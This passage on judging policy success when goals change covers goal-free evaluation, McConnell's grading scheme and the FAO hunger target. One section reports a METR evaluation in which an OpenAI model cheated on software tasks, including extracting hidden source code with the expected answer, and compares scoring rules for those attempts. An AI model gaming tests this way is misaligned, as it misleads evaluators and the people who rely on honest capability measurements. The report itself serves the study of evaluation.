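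Scriven's answer was to judge effects by the needs of the people affected instead of by the evaluator's preferences. This helps because the evaluator can look for evidence of needs, and other people can dispute it. It doesn't remove the problem, because people disagree about what counts as a need, and somebody still has to choose between saving a few lives and giving thousands of people a small benefit. The evaluator should therefore publish the list of needs used, and preferably write it before looking at the effects so that they don't influence the list. Clinical researchers register their outcomes in advance for the same reason.

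Donors also cannot learn from a goal-free evaluation whether they got what they paid for. An evaluator can solve this by first looking for effects without knowing the goals, then comparing what she found with every version of the goals. She has to work in this order because she cannot forget a goal once she knows it. Even then, she may lack a baseline. If nobody recorded malaria deaths before the programme began, she cannot tell how far they have fallen.

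### Successful in one way and not in another

A policy can also succeed in some respects and fail in others. In *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between*, the political scientist Allan McConnell divides policy into three parts. *Process* is how a government makes the policy, including whether it gets the decision it wanted, by legitimate means and with lasting support. *Programme* is what the policy does, including whether it produces the intended outcomes and benefits the right people. *Politics* is how the policy affects the government's reputation, chances of re-election and control of the agenda.

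McConnell grades each part on a scale of five. The table gives a shortened version of his scale for programmes.

| Grade | Outcomes | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Achieved | Almost none |
| Resilient success | Broadly achieved, with some shortfalls | Stronger than expected, but weaker than support |
| Conflicted success | Partly achieved, alongside unwanted results | About equal to support |
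| Precarious success | Small gains, overwhelmed by failures | Stronger than support |
| Failure | Not achieved | Almost universal |

He counts the Dutch system of dikes and dams as a success, because it keeps more than half the population from drowning and hardly anyone opposes it. Britain's Child Support Agency was a precarious success. It made some absent fathers pay, but it made so many errors that the government eventually closed it. The British poll tax, a local tax on each adult, was a failure. It was expensive to collect and led to protests.

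The three parts often conflict. A government with a large majority can easily pass a law that doesn't work, because nobody forced the government to correct the flaws. The supersonic airliner Concorde improved relations between Britain and France but lost money. The European Union's farm policy achieved its aim of self-sufficiency in food so thoroughly that it produced embarrassing surpluses, known as "butter mountains".

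McConnell's scheme is useful when a goal has changed because it judges the change separately from the results. One of his tests of process is whether the government preserved its policy goals. Governments did badly on this test, since they replaced the Summit's goal within four years. The programme's grade depends on which version of the goal is used. The fight against hunger looks like a resilient success by the MDG target, but it is a conflicted success at best by the Summit's wording, because governments achieved only 29% of the planned reduction. Politically, it probably did better than either grade, because governments could say they had almost halved hunger and few voters would have checked.

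But McConnell includes opposition in his definition of success, so a policy that achieves its goals can still fall short of full success if enough people object to it. This makes sense for politics but is awkward for programmes, because Pogge's objections lower a programme's grade, and an agency can raise its grade by changing its goal so quietly that nobody objects. An assessment of whether fewer people are hungry should leave opposition out.

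In *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, Bovens and 't Hart (2016) do separate these questions, distinguishing a policy's measured performance from its reputation. They complain that McConnell's tests of process are mostly about reputation too. They describe an Australian programme of subsidised home insulation that shut down after four young workers died within a few weeks. The death rate across its 200,000 installations was below the industry average, but the public saw a fiasco and the minister lost his job. They also see "no self-evident yardstick" for how far a policy can depart from its plan before it counts as a failure. A grade is therefore much more useful if the evaluator says which plan she judged the policy against.

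### One AI model with three scores

Evaluators can report several criteria without choosing the most flattering one. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

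GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
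| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first rule treats a solution as worthless if the model broke the task's rules to get it, which is sensible for someone who wants to delegate honest work. The third measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means. Leaving the attempts out is not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

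METR gave all three results and said which rule it usually used, so readers can see that it did not pick a rule to suit this model. It also said that none of the results was a robust measurement. Publishing several results can show how much they depend on the rule, but it can't make any of them reliable. METR instead based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared with it.

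### Keeping a record of changes

Anyone who changes a goal can make success much easier to judge by keeping a short record of the original wording, the date of each change, the reason for it, who decided, and the result under every version. People are most likely to leave out the last item, since it may mean reporting a failure next to a success.

The table fills in such a record for the hunger target. The results use the final figures from 2015, except in the last row.

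| Date | Goal or change | Who decided | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Original: halve the number of undernourished people from its "present level" by 2015 | Governments at the World Food Summit | – | About 29% of planned reduction |
| 2000 | Proportion replaces number | UN member states | FAO's summary gives none | 54%, if measured from about 2000 |
| 2001 | Baseline moves to 1990, and scope narrows to developing regions | Kofi Annan and his advisers, according to Pogge | FAO's summary gives none | 89% |
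| Early 2000s | FAO scores the Summit goal from 1990–92 instead of 1996 | FAO | Unclear; there was no figure for 1996 at the time of the Summit | 43% |
| 2012 | New method of estimating undernourishment | FAO, after an expert review | To improve the estimates | Fall in the MDG proportion by 2010 becomes 40% instead of 20% |

The column for reasons is the weakest part of this record, and readers need it most when they apply the tests for a reasonable change. FAO may have had a good reason to start from 1990–92, for example that those were the latest figures available when governments met in Rome. If someone had written that down at the time, Pogge would have had less cause to see the choice of baseline as an attempt to hide a rise in hunger. Whoever makes a change should therefore fill in the row on the same day.

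The record should also keep the original starting figure and recalculate it whenever the method changes. In 2015, FAO's main table included a figure for 1990–92 recalculated by its new method, but none for 1996, the starting point of the promise governments originally made in Rome. A reader who wants to check that promise has to find the 1996 figure elsewhere.
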